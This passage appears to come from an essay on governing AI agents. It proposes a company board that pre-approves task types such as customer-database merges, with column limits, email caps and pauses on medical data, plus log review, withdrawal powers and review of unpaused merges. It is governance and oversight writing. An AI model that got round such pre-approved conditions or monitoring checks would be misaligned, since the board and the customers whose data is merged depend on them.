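None of these boards could have met at 10:40 to discuss the health complaints. A company board could still be useful if it approved types of task in advance. It might decide that agents may merge customer databases if they copy only listed columns, send no more than a set number of emails and pause when they find medical information. Software would check each merge against those conditions, and the manager would handle the pauses. The board would read the logs every few months, or sooner after a serious problem, and change the conditions. Bengio and colleagues similarly think that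 releasing agents requires continued reassessment, not a one-time approval.

The board would need the power to withdraw permission for a type of task, and at least one member who doesn't benefit when those tasks are completed. It would also have to review merges that ran without a pause, because a column of medical notes that no agent read would still end up in the new database.
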